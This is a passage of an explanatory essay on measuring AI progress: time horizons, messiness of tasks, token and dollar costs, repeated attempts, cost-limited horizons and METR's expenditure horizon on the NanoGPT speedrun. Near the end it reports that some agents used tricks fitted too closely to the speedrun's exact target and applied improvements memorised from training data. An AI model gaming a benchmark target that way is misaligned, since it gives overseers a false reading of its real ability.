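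When the curve is this flat, small improvements in success rate also produce large changes in the time horizon. Raising the log-odds of success by 0.27 at every length adds less than seven percentage points to a 60% success rate, but it makes the horizon ten times longer. With the slope of 1.08 from METR's data, the same improvement makes the horizon only 1.8 times longer. If the curve were almost flat, a negligible improvement could produce a very short doubling time. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the change in success rate at a given length.

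### What length leaves out

Even on METR's tasks, AI systems sometimes do much better or worse than human time predicts. Kwa and colleagues tried to explain these differences with their 16 features of messy work, one of which is a limited supply of something the task requires, such as a fixed number of guesses. Two contractors and a researcher judged which features each task had.

The number of messy features in a task accounted for about a quarter of the variation in success that task length did not explain. Two of the hardest tasks for their length required the system to work out a hidden mathematical function, and each test of the function was costly. A system that usually learns by trying something and reading the error message loses its main advantage there.

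Kwa and colleagues warn that they chose features they expected to trouble the systems of the time. Their messiness ratings may therefore overstate how much messiness matters in general, and may work less well for much older or newer systems.

A 2026 analysis tried to improve on earlier work by using newer systems, but found almost no task properties that explained why systems did better or worse than human time predicted. A researcher had GPT-5.4 enter the environment of each HCAST and RE-Bench task and grade it on about 25 properties, such as whether a system could easily check its own score or whether the task resembled likely training data. The researcher then compared these grades with how far four systems, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, had exceeded or fallen short of the success predicted from human time.

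Only one of the properties the researcher singled out in advance had a statistically significant effect in the expected direction. Systems did somewhat better when a task needed only known approaches, though this effect was barely significant on one of three measures. The researcher still believes that AI ability is uneven and attributes the null result mainly to the method and the narrow range of tasks. An error in a task's human time would also make the task look unexpectedly easy or hard for AI, which could hide a real effect. The researcher's best guess is that systems do well when a task is close to their training data and when they can improve a solution in small steps, but the analysis doesn't establish this.

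### Difficulty without a common unit

Some critics think that no correction for messiness could make human time a good measure of difficulty, because tasks are difficult in ways that have no common unit. *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, a 2025 essay, compares Claude Shannon, who took about five years to discover information theory, with Roald Amundsen, who took about three to sail through the Northwest Passage. It makes little sense to call Amundsen's achievement three fifths as hard. Digging a canal across Mexico by hand, persuading a head of state to end a war and discovering the laws of electromagnetism are all difficult for entirely different reasons.

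The essay also proposes that a good measure of agency should help describe differences between people, but nobody would explain the achievements of Isaac Newton or James Watt by the length of their time horizons. A commenter replied that AI systems may have very different limits from people, so a measure could be useful for only one of them. That is a fair answer, but it doesn't provide a common unit for people and AI.

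Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI progress, and the computer scientist Ernest Davis make a similar objection in *The latest AI scaling graph*. They point out that the time needed to count the words in a passage depends almost entirely on its length. By choosing different passages and questions, one could probably build one reasonable collection of tasks that gives GPT-4 a horizon of 30 seconds and another that gives it 20 minutes, so they consider METR's figure of four minutes arbitrary. Songwriting raises the same problem, since Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon and Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" on and off for half a decade.

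Marcus is right that a horizon is specific to the set of tasks used to measure it, and METR's results on computer use support him. METR's rule against tasks that are long only because they are repetitive would exclude his longest passages, but that rule is itself a choice about which tasks count. His conclusion that the chart can't support any predictions is still too strong, because human time accounts for 83% of the variation in success on METR's tasks.

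The main reply to both critics is that a measure can track progress without capturing what makes a task difficult. A commenter on the essay compared METR's trend to scaling laws, the regular relation between the resources used to train a language model and how well it predicts text. Nobody had shown from first principles that better text prediction should go with so many other abilities, but it did. The essay's author concedes that a measure only needs to correlate with what people care about, and cites Raven's Matrices, a test of abstract pattern puzzles, as a strange measure that turned out to be useful. He or she still thinks the evidence is stronger for scaling laws than for time horizons.

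This reply works well for comparing systems on METR's tasks. Their ranking would stay the same even if the hours on the axis were wrong, since rescaled ability scores give almost the same chart. The reply is much less useful for applying the hours to other kinds of work, because the correlation between human time and difficulty for AI is weak or absent in many ordinary jobs.

Forecasting also assumes that the correlation will continue beyond the tasks already tested. The essay questions this because METR's tasks have precise, automatically checkable goals, while many important problems are hard partly because nobody knows in advance what a solution would look like. It compares forecasting transformative AI from such tasks to predicting the moon landing from Paleolithic canoeing records. Nguyen and Fithian raise a narrower statistical concern, that METR's tasks end at about 30 hours and difficulty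 may not keep rising at the same rate among longer ones. The conversion curve could flatten again or become much steeper beyond that point, and checks that assume a straight line wouldn't detect either change.

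## Measuring how much compute and search a solution takes

A solution that costs ten cents and one that costs ten thousand dollars count the same on the scales of human time and AI difficulty. A compute scale separates them, but every available unit distorts the measurement somewhat.

### Tokens, dollars and hours

The most direct measure of compute is the number of arithmetic operations the hardware performs. It stays the same when prices change or the same program runs on a faster chip. But AI companies rarely publish the details needed to calculate it, such as the size of their models, so evaluators usually count something else.

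Tokens are easy to count, but a token from a large model generally takes more operations than one from a small model. Tokens also differ in price. An agent sends much the same text back to the model at every step. The provider can cache its processing of that text and charge less for reading it again. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) broke down the cost of a coding agent at the list prices of Kimi K3, an openly available model. At low effort, cached input made up 89.9% of the tokens but 26.8% of the cost. Output made up 3.6% of the tokens and 53.6% of the cost.

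Measuring cost in dollars combines input and output tokens into one number, but which of two tasks costs more can depend on the relative prices of those tokens. Suppose Task A uses 100,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, while Task B uses 20,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens. At $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, Task A costs 10.5 cents and Task B costs 7 cents. If the output price rises to $10 per million, Task A costs 11 cents and Task B costs 12 cents. *Token Complexity Theory for AI-Augmented Computing* (2026) proves that a change in relative prices can reverse the order of two tasks in this way.

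Prices also change for reasons unrelated to how much computation a task needs. Providers offer discounts that don't appear in list prices, and competition can reduce their margins. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, so the hardware for a fixed amount of computation gets about a third cheaper every year.

Elapsed time matters to anyone waiting for an answer, but it doesn't reliably measure compute, because a hundred copies of a model running in parallel can use a hundred hours of computation in one hour. The number of attempts isn't a reliable measure either, because one attempt may use a thousand tokens and another ten million.

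Whether a budget is set in tokens or dollars also affects which systems it favours. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a set of unsolved problems on which every model gets one million output tokens per attempt. An attempt can therefore cost more with an expensive model than with a cheap one, whereas a limit in dollars would give the cheap model more tokens.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

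A system can use more compute on a task either by reasoning for longer in a single attempt or by making many attempts and keeping one that works. The compute needed for many attempts is easy to calculate if they are independent and a reliable checker recognises a correct answer.

Suppose each attempt costs $0.50 and has a 2% chance of success. Someone who stops at the first success needs 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50 attempts on average, which cost $25. But 50 attempts don't guarantee a success. The chance that all *n* attempts fail is 0.98ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

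| Maximum number of attempts | Maximum cost | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.50 | 2% |
| 35 | $17.50 | 51% |
| 50 | $25.00 | 64% |
| 149 | $74.50 | 95% |
| 228 | $114.00 | 99% |

A 95% chance of success therefore requires a budget of about $75, three times the average cost. If checking each answer costs $0.10, the average rises from $25 to $30. Even so, a weak model with a good checker can be cheaper on average than a strong model that costs $40 per attempt and always succeeds. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that many attempts by a weaker model were sometimes a cost-effective way to outperform a single attempt by a stronger one.

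### Attempts that fail together

This calculation assumes that the chance of success is 2% on the particular problem being attempted. A system that scores 2% on a benchmark may solve one problem in 50 every time and never solve the others. In that case, 149 attempts at every problem still give a score of 2%. If the system has a 4% chance on half of the problems and no chance on the rest, 149 attempts raise its score to about 50%, and more attempts can't raise it above 50%.

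The score after *k* attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ across the problems, where *p* is the chance of success on each one. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) uses this formula and warns that scores for one attempt and for many can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each problem, and its developers then train it to solve 30% of them every time and the rest never. Its score with one attempt rises from 10% to 30%, while its score with 256 attempts falls from almost 100% to 30%.

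GPT-5 Pro, for example, solved six of the 48 FrontierMath Tier 4 problems in each of two runs, and Epoch AI counted eight different problems solved across both. If every problem had been equally likely to be solved in each run, the expected total would have been about 11. One would expect this overlap given METR's finding that a system's runs on the same task usually all succeed or all fail.

### Choosing an answer without a reliable checker

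Making many attempts at a problem is of little use unless a correct one can be identified. *Large Language Monkeys* measured coverage, the share of problems on which at least one attempt is correct. For a small Llama 3 model on competition mathematics, coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. The results of common methods for choosing an answer, such as majority voting or scoring the answers with another model, stopped improving beyond about 100 attempts.

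*Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) found a similar gap with far fewer attempts. Going from 8 to 16 attempts raised coverage on a hard set of geometry problems from 60.3% to 68.9%, but a trained selection method chose the right answer on about 38% of the problems in both cases.

Voting can even lower accuracy. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 40% of the time, a majority of 101 independent answers has only about a 2% chance of being right. More votes help on questions the model usually gets right and hurt on those it usually gets wrong. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Chen and colleagues that voting accuracy can rise and fall as the number of answers grows, depending on the mix of easy and hard questions.

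An imperfect checker causes the most trouble on hard problems, where few attempts are correct. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones. If 2% of attempts are correct, the first accepted answer is right about 67% of the time. If only 0.1% are correct, it is right about 9% of the time, because there are about 1,000 wrong attempts for every correct one and the checker accepts about 10 of them. Checking an answer twice helps only if the checker doesn't make the same mistake both times.

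### Why search grows so quickly

Many tasks require a sequence of choices, such as the moves in a game or the steps of a proof. With *b* options at each of *d* steps, there are *b*ᵈ possible sequences. A lock with six dials of ten digits each has a million possible combinations. With ten options at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ sequences, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need more than 3,000 years to try them all.

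A better guide reduces *b*. If it narrows ten options to three at every step without discarding the right one, only 3²⁰ sequences remain, or about 3.5 billion, and the same computer can check them all in less than four seconds. Checking each step separately reduces the work even more. Someone who can feel each dial of the lock click at the right setting has to try at most ten settings per dial, or 60 in total. The work then grows as *b* × *d* instead of *b*ᵈ.

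Language models usually propose steps that seem promising rather than try every option, so the number of attempts they need depends on how good their proposals are. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model can't recover from a wrong one. If it gets each step right about 82% of the time, roughly 2% of its attempts succeed, so at $0.50 per attempt a solution costs about $25 on average. At 90% per step, the average cost is about $4, and at 70% it is more than $600.

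Compute cost therefore depends on the system as well as the task. A solution may cost $600 because the task requires a lot of search, or because this particular model guides the search poorly. A better model can sharply reduce the cost of solving the same task.

### Score against budget

Extra spending can turn failures into successes, so a system's score depends on the budget per task. Suppose one system scores 40% at $1 per task and 45% at $100, while another scores 25% at $1 and 70% at $100. The first is better at the lower budget and the second at the higher one, so testing them at only one budget would not show how they compare at the other.

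McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, drew such curves for up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. They gave the models far more tokens than usual, replaced old parts of long runs with summaries so the models could continue, and allowed up to 999 submissions per run. Each model had ten runs per task, or five on the two cybersecurity benchmarks. The researchers recorded how many tokens each run had used when it first reached its best score.

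On five of the benchmarks, they compared the scores at their limits with those at the largest budgets that evaluators typically use.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Average gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
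| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The small gain on TerminalBench is partly due to the small increase in its budget, and all six models were still improving at the limit. HealthBench scores barely changed even with several hundred times as many tokens. The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems, and the gains varied widely between models. The two oldest models tested on FrontierMath tended to stop improving earlier than the newer ones, so a small budget can hide progress between model generations.

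These curves somewhat overstate performance because a run counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct. In half of the runs on these five benchmarks, the software told the model whether each submission was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised scores by 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. Someone with a real question has no answer key to check submissions against. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks.

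They also compared spending a fixed budget on one long attempt with dividing it among several shorter ones. Dividing it worked best on the two question-and-answer tests. It worked worst on tasks in which a model works in a software environment, probably because starting again there discards useful work.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, by MIRI, a research nonprofit concerned with AI risk, argues that performance plateaus past a certain number of tokens. Its trend line averages the ten best models at each level of token use, so it mixes the effect of using more tokens with differences between models. The curves for individual models are less uniform. On a set of hacking challenges, for example, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues included were still improving at 50 million tokens. But even if performance rises steadily with every tenfold increase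 in tokens, returns diminish, because each gain takes ten times as many tokens as the one before.

### What a solved Erdős problem costs

FrontierMath Erdős tested five models on 68 unsolved problems, allowing each model one attempt per problem with a limit of 72 hours and $300. GPT-6 Astra disproved problem 74 in 15 hours for $218 and proved problem 126 in 16 hours for $247. The other four models solved nothing. Assuming $300 per attempt, Adamczewski and Bloom estimate the expected cost of a solution at roughly $10,000.

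OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so the evaluators used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. Failed attempts that seemed to have cost $300 had cost $545 to $572. Astra had also disproved problem 1, but Adamczewski and Bloom removed that solution from the score because its true cost, $405, was over budget. If OpenAI had charged Sol's prices for Astra, the same computation would have given a score of 4% instead of 3%.

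Epoch AI made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different agent set-ups. Across all attempts, which cost more than $220,000 in total, the model solved five of the 68 problems at least once. This isn't a benchmark score because the extra attempts didn't follow the benchmark's rules.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47, $84, $150, $183, $218, $271 |
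| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154, $194, $247, $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405, $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | none |

The 14 successful attempts together cost about $4,600, or 2% of the total spent on all attempts. Reporting only this amount would understate the cost of finding the solutions by a factor of about 50.

The successes are also much too concentrated to come from independent attempts with equal odds. About 7% of the attempts in the table succeeded. If that were the chance on every problem, the probability of solving problem 74 in all six attempts would be roughly one in seven million. For that problem, a larger budget mainly made success more certain. A $100 limit would have been enough for two of the six solutions, $200 for four and $300 for all six.

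The failures are less conclusive because Astra made only about three attempts at each of the 56 unsolved problems. If it could solve a problem 30% of the time, it would still fail three times in a row about a third of the time. Astra may therefore have been able to solve some of these problems with a moderately larger budget.

Lean checks proofs reliably, which makes this kind of search worthwhile, but using it also makes each solution more expensive, because a model may have to rebuild known results that the Lean library lacks. Epoch AI cites an earlier AI proof about distances between points that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines of Lean code. The costs in the table are for proofs that Lean accepts, and finding the underlying idea may have cost much less.

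By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI had listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, many of them in a release of more than 700 proofs by OpenAI. Comparing the cost of those solutions with the cost of Epoch's would require knowing how many attempts OpenAI made and how much it spent on the failed ones.

### The price of a fixed score

Researchers can also fix the score and measure the lowest cost of reaching it. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) did this for three benchmarks in *The Price of Progress*. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest available list prices between April 2024 and November 2025. They then estimated how the cost of a given score changed over time, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

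| Benchmark | Yearly fall in the price of a given score | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32.2 |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as a five- to tenfold fall in price each year, though the software estimate is too uncertain to rule out a rise. They attribute about a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms. To isolate this effect, they looked at openly available models, whose prices should include little profit, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware.

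Over the same period, the cost of running the best model on each benchmark grew by a factor of three to 18 each year. Both trends can occur at once. If computation becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly higher score requires 100 times as much of it, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. On GPQA Diamond, scores improved only about half as fast when the researchers held cost fixed, so higher spending accompanied much of the apparent progress. The effect was smaller on the other two benchmarks.

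The rate of decline also depends on which score is held fixed. On GPQA Diamond, prices fell by a factor of 31 per year in the highest band of scores and only 1.7 in the lowest. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* reports a faster decline, equivalent to a factor of 64 per year. On WeirdML, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 cost about $0.60 per task, and a version of Llama later matched its score for about $0.0014. That comparison starts in 2023, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that prices may have fallen unusually fast in those early years.

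Ord argues that growing reliance on inference compute creates a lasting economic burden, because companies pay for inference every time a model is used, whereas they can spread the cost of training over many uses. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* replies that the burden may not last, since the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly. That is a good answer for someone who needs a fixed level of performance, but not for someone who always wants the best available model.

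### Price per token and price per completed task

A falling price per token doesn't necessarily make completed tasks cheaper. If attempts are independent and a free checker recognises success, then:

average cost of a completed task = price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ chance of success

Suppose an old model costs $10 per million tokens, uses 20,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds half the time. A completed task then costs $0.40 on average. A newer model costs $4 per million tokens, uses 100,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time, so a completed task costs $0.50. The price per token has fallen by 60%, but the price per completed task has risen by 25%. The price per completed task can also fall, because newer models don't always use more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that on four of six benchmarks, newer models needed fewer output tokens for the tasks they could solve.

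In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) estimated that the price per token for a given level of capability fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026 (95% confidence interval 10% to 59%). The list prices of individual models fell by only about 7% a year. Most of the decline in the price of a given capability level came from new models that were more capable than their predecessors but cost about the same.

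The 40% figure depends on a capability scale that Zhu built with a form of item response theory. When Zhu removed six benchmarks that might have leaked into training data, the ranking of models hardly changed (correlation 0.998), but the estimated price decline shrank by roughly half on a log scale under two of the three statistical methods. Price estimates like this one depend on the distances between ratings, which are much less certain than their order.

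Zhu found no clear change in prices for completed tasks. One estimate showed them rising and another showed them falling, but both margins of error were wide enough to include the opposite trend. Zhu has since withdrawn the result for completed tasks reported in the paper's first version.

The main limitation is that the token counts come from a single set of measurements in July or August 2026, which Zhu applied to all earlier months, so the data can't show whether a model's token use changed over time. The data also use list prices, which leave out discounts, and cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in a study by Epoch's Emberson and Roodman. They estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of performance had fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. Zhu's result is too imprecise to contradict that estimate, and a better test would need token counts from every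 month.

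## Comparing what the machine spends with what a person would cost

In October 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI used about $2,400 worth of coding agents a day, up from $1,500 in September, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. At the 90th percentile the figure was $23,000. The rise in the median doesn't show that the agents' work became more expensive, because researchers were also using more of it. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports a rise from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days of agent work per researcher per day. To find out whether AI work is getting more expensive, one has to compare the cost of a single task with what a person would charge.

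### Larger tasks and dearer solutions

In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, the AI safety group Redwood Research gives two reasons why the cost of a single task can rise. AI systems may be taking on larger tasks, for which a person would also charge more, or they may cost more relative to a person on tasks of the same size. Redwood Research uses "inference scaling" only for a rise in cost relative to a person.

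Suppose a person costs $100 an hour, and two new systems both have horizons four times as long as an old one.

| | Time horizon | Cost of a task at the horizon | Cost of a person | AI share of human cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 1 hour | $5 | $100 | 5% |
| System X | 4 hours | $20 | $400 | 5% |
| System Y | 4 hours | $200 | $400 | 50% |

System X costs four times as much per task as the old system, but a person would also cost four times as much for these longer tasks. If developers repeat this improvement, the next system will do 16-hour tasks for $80 each, still 5% of what a person would cost. If they repeat System Y's improvement instead, a 16-hour task will cost $8,000, five times as much as a person.

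Redwood Research describes a frontier, a curve showing the longest time horizon available at each budget. For people the curve is a straight line, since twice the budget pays for a task twice as long. AI systems probably start on a similar line at a lower cost, but their curve then flattens as extra spending helps less. A more capable system costs a little less, and its curve stays straight for longer. An eight-hour task that lay on the flat part of the old curve, and cost nearly as much as hiring a person, may then cost only a few per cent of what the person would. The best system for one part of the frontier needn't be the best for another. MIRI found that larger models gain more per token on harder and longer tasks, while smaller models gain more on easier ones.

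Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 came from completing larger tasks at a similar share of human cost. It allows for exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably depended on using much more computation relative to human cost. The distinction between these two kinds of progress is useful, but the post's charts use invented data, so its claim about 2025 is an informed guess rather than a measurement.

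A reader of the post suggested checking whether inference costs double faster than time horizons. If horizons double every four months and the cost of a task at the horizon doubles every three, after a year the tasks are eight times as long and cost 16 times as much, so the machine's cost as a share of the human cost has doubled.

### Ord's hourly costs

Toby Ord had tried a similar check in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* and came to a less comfortable conclusion. He divided the cost of a task by the time it takes a person, to get an hourly rate comparable with a wage. He couldn't use METR's total spending, because METR keeps running a system until its performance stops improving, and sometimes long after that. Instead he read the costs off a METR chart that shows how each system's horizon grew as spending on it increased. On that chart, a human software engineer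 costs at best $120 an hour.

| System and point on its curve | Cost per hour of human time | Share of human cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, at its cheapest | $0.40 | 0.3% |
| Grok 4, where its final plateau begins | $13 | 11% |
| GPT-5, 45-minute tasks | $13 | 11% |
| GPT-5, two-hour tasks | $120 | 100% |
| o3, at its cheapest | $40 | 33% |
| o3, at its full horizon of 1.5 hours | $350 | 292% |

Systems with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly rates, even when Ord compared each system at its cheapest point. He considers this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that METR's trend depends partly on spending that can't keep growing.

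The evidence for rates near or above the human one is weak, though. It comes from GPT-5 and o3, both made by OpenAI, and Ord notes that METR seems to have estimated the prices of OpenAI's models from those of an earlier one. If o3's true cost was a third of the estimate, its rate at the full horizon was about the same as a person's. The chart also shows how far a system had got at each point in a run with a generous budget, and it may have been able to do much more for the same money if told to work cheaply. Some models gave their answers only at the last moment, so they look worse at small budgets than they are. Ord plotted costs against horizons, not release dates, so the chart doesn't directly show a trend over time.

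His other argument compares systems on the same questions, which rules out larger tasks as an explanation. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord looked at Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained with reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts) to reason at length. He assumed that Anthropic had started from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He estimated how much better the new model would do with the same number of tokens as the old one, and attributed the rest of the improvement to using more tokens.

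| Benchmark | Gain with equal tokens (points) | Further gain from more tokens (points) | Share of gain from more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH Level 5, the longest reasoning used 30 times as many tokens. This is also inference scaling in Redwood Research's sense, since the questions didn't change. But if the original cost was tiny, the cost can still be tiny after a thirtyfold increase. Suppose a question would take a person an hour, at $100, and tokens cost $10 per million. Going from 1,000 tokens to 30,000 raises the model's cost from one cent to 30 cents, or 0.3% of the human cost. Another thirtyfold increase would raise the model's cost to 9% of the human cost, and one more would raise it to 270%. Ord is right that developers can't repeat this kind of gain many times at a given price,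 but his percentages don't show how close they are to the limit.

The division between training and spending is also somewhat artificial. Ord himself says that training taught the model to make good use of longer reasoning, so the further gain needed both. He also had only one pair of models.

### A horizon with a cost limit

In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, Ord said he wouldn't be surprised if METR's horizons kept rising partly because of higher spending, since a measure that ignores cost might barely show the problem. One remedy is a cost-limited horizon, which measures how long people take to do the longest tasks that a system completes half the time while spending no more than a set share of the human cost.

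The limit matters most where extra spending helps only a little. Redwood Research thinks that for some kinds of work, especially work that is easy to check, doubling the horizon may take about eight times as much computation. Suppose a system does four-hour tasks for $20 and follows that pattern for longer tasks, while a person still costs $100 an hour.

| Human time | Cost of a person | Cost of the AI system | AI share of human cost |
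|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | $400 | $20 | 5% |
| 8 hours | $800 | $160 | 20% |
| 16 hours | $1,600 | $1,280 | 80% |
| 32 hours | $3,200 | $10,240 | 320% |
| 64 hours | $6,400 | $81,920 | 1,280% |

An evaluator willing to spend $82,000 on a task would report a horizon of 64 hours. The horizon falls to about 18 hours if the system may cost no more than a person, and to eight hours if it may cost no more than a fifth as much.

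A rough calculation from Ord's figures puts GPT-5's horizon at about two hours and 17 minutes without a cost limit, but only about 45 minutes if it may spend no more than 11% of the human cost. o3 has no horizon with a limit of 25%, because even at its cheapest it costs a third as much as a person. All the doubts about the chart also apply to these numbers, and a system set up to save money would probably do better.

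A cost-limited horizon also depends on whose labor cost it uses. METR's contractors took five to 18 times as long as maintainers, so at equal hourly pay, a solution that costs 20% as much as a contractor costs 100% to 360% as much as a maintainer. The same system could therefore save money for a company that would otherwise hire a freelancer, but not for one whose own staff know the code.

### METR's expenditure horizon

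A limited horizon still counts each task as a success or a failure. For work that can always be improved a little further, such as making a program faster, METR (2026) proposed the expenditure horizon, the amount of money that buys the same improvement whether it is spent on an AI agent or on human labour. The agent achieves more than people do on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

This assumes that the agent runs out of ideas sooner than people do. METR explains the assumption with a model of apple picking. An agent that can reach only the low branches picks those apples quickly and cheaply, but running it again doesn't double the harvest because the low apples are gone. If agents stop falling behind at large budgets, the two curves no longer cross and the expenditure horizon has no finite value. If that happened across all AI research, it would count as full automation by many definitions.

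METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight graphics chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes over 82 records. To estimate the cost of human progress, METR interviewed two leading contributors, who had spent 142 hours on six records that together made training 9.8% faster. It also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind every record, then corrected for the model's underestimates of the hours the contributors reported. METR settled on about 16 hours for each 1% improvement, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which it rounded to $2,500.

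Six models then worked alone from record 78, set in March 2026. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of its experiments on 32 graphics chips. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains vanished when METR timed their solutions again. Training times vary a little between runs, so a model that tries many versions and keeps the fastest will often keep one that was fast by chance. The other four models made real improvements, with expenditure horizons from $600 to $3,300. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and had a horizon of $2,300, while Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5% and had the longest horizon. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human labour would have bought an improvement of about 4%.

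The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted only the changes that account for roughly 60% of Claude Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's. He praised GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data but described most of the agents' work as "fiddling with knobs". He would have rejected tricks that depended too closely on the exact target, such as freezing part of the model just before it reached that target.

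The human cost is the least certain part of the calculation. The two contributors' records took from about four hours of work per 1% to more than 50. The 95% interval for METR's correction to the model's estimates would alone allow a cost of about $1,600 to $3,900 per 1%. Most of the omissions make the human cost look too low. METR left out the research that inspired some of the records, and time spent thinking and talking about ideas. One contributor put that background time at about 500 hours over the year, or 28 hours for each of his 18 records, which is more than the average of 24 hours the two contributors reported spending directly on a record.

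METR recalculated the horizons of the two best models with a lower and a higher human cost.

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR argues that errors in the human cost should mostly preserve the comparison between models, but the table only partly supports this. Raising the human cost by a factor of 2.5, from the lowest estimate to the middle one, makes Claude Opus 4.8's horizon more than 27 times longer and moves it from behind GPT-5.5 to ahead of it. The highest figure also exceeds the $10,000 limit on a run, so it must depend on an assumption about what the agent would have found with more money. The speed-up itself, 1% or 1.5%, is much more reliable than the dollar figure derived from it.

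Training data can also distort the result. In earlier runs that started from a November 2024 record, some models applied improvements they had memorized from later records. METR found no sign of this after it moved the start to record 78, but AI had set at least one record by then, which left fewer easy gains. METR also doesn't know whether OpenAI or Anthropic train their models on the speedrun.

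The biggest omission is people working with AI. The speedrun contest also has a precise goal, cheap tests and steady progress, whereas much research has none of these. METR concludes that agents working alone had made little difference to the speedrun, on which people had done an estimated $250,000 worth of labour.

### Deciding whether to hand over the work

Someone who gave an agent a budget equal to its expenditure horizon could waste most of it. Suppose an agent makes a program 1% faster for $500 and then finds nothing more, while people charge $2,500 for each 1%. The expenditure horizon is $2,500, but it makes more sense to stop the agent at $500 and pay people for any further speedup. This saves $2,000 on the first 1%, an amount METR calls the cost saving. METR considers it closer to the agent's economic value than the horizon is, though harder to estimate.

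For a task that either succeeds or fails, an agent that costs the same as a person is usually a bad deal. On Ord's figures, GPT-5 and a person each cost $240 for a two-hour task, but GPT-5 fails half the time. If a person then has to start again, the average total is $240 + ½ × $240 = $360. Counting the cost of checking the work, the agent saves money only if:

cost of the AI attempt + cost of checking < chance of success × cost of a person

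According to OpenAI figures reported by TechRadar, its agents completed an estimated 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. At $150 an hour, a three-hour task costs $450, so the attempt and the check may together cost up to 46% of that, or $207, compared with about $104 in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate was 35%, so the limit for a six-hour task is $315, about one and a half times the limit for a task half as long. Failures that go unnoticed or do damage would lower these limits.

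Wages may also be a poor measure of what the work is worth. An agent can start at once and work overnight, and a partly finished attempt may save a person time. In the discussion thread with Ord, a commenter doubted that a task twice as long is exactly twice as valuable, as a constant hourly wage implies. If longer tasks are worth disproportionately more, using an agent could still be worthwhile even as its cost rises relative to a person's. OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing resources. These are guesses by heavy users at a company that sells such agents.

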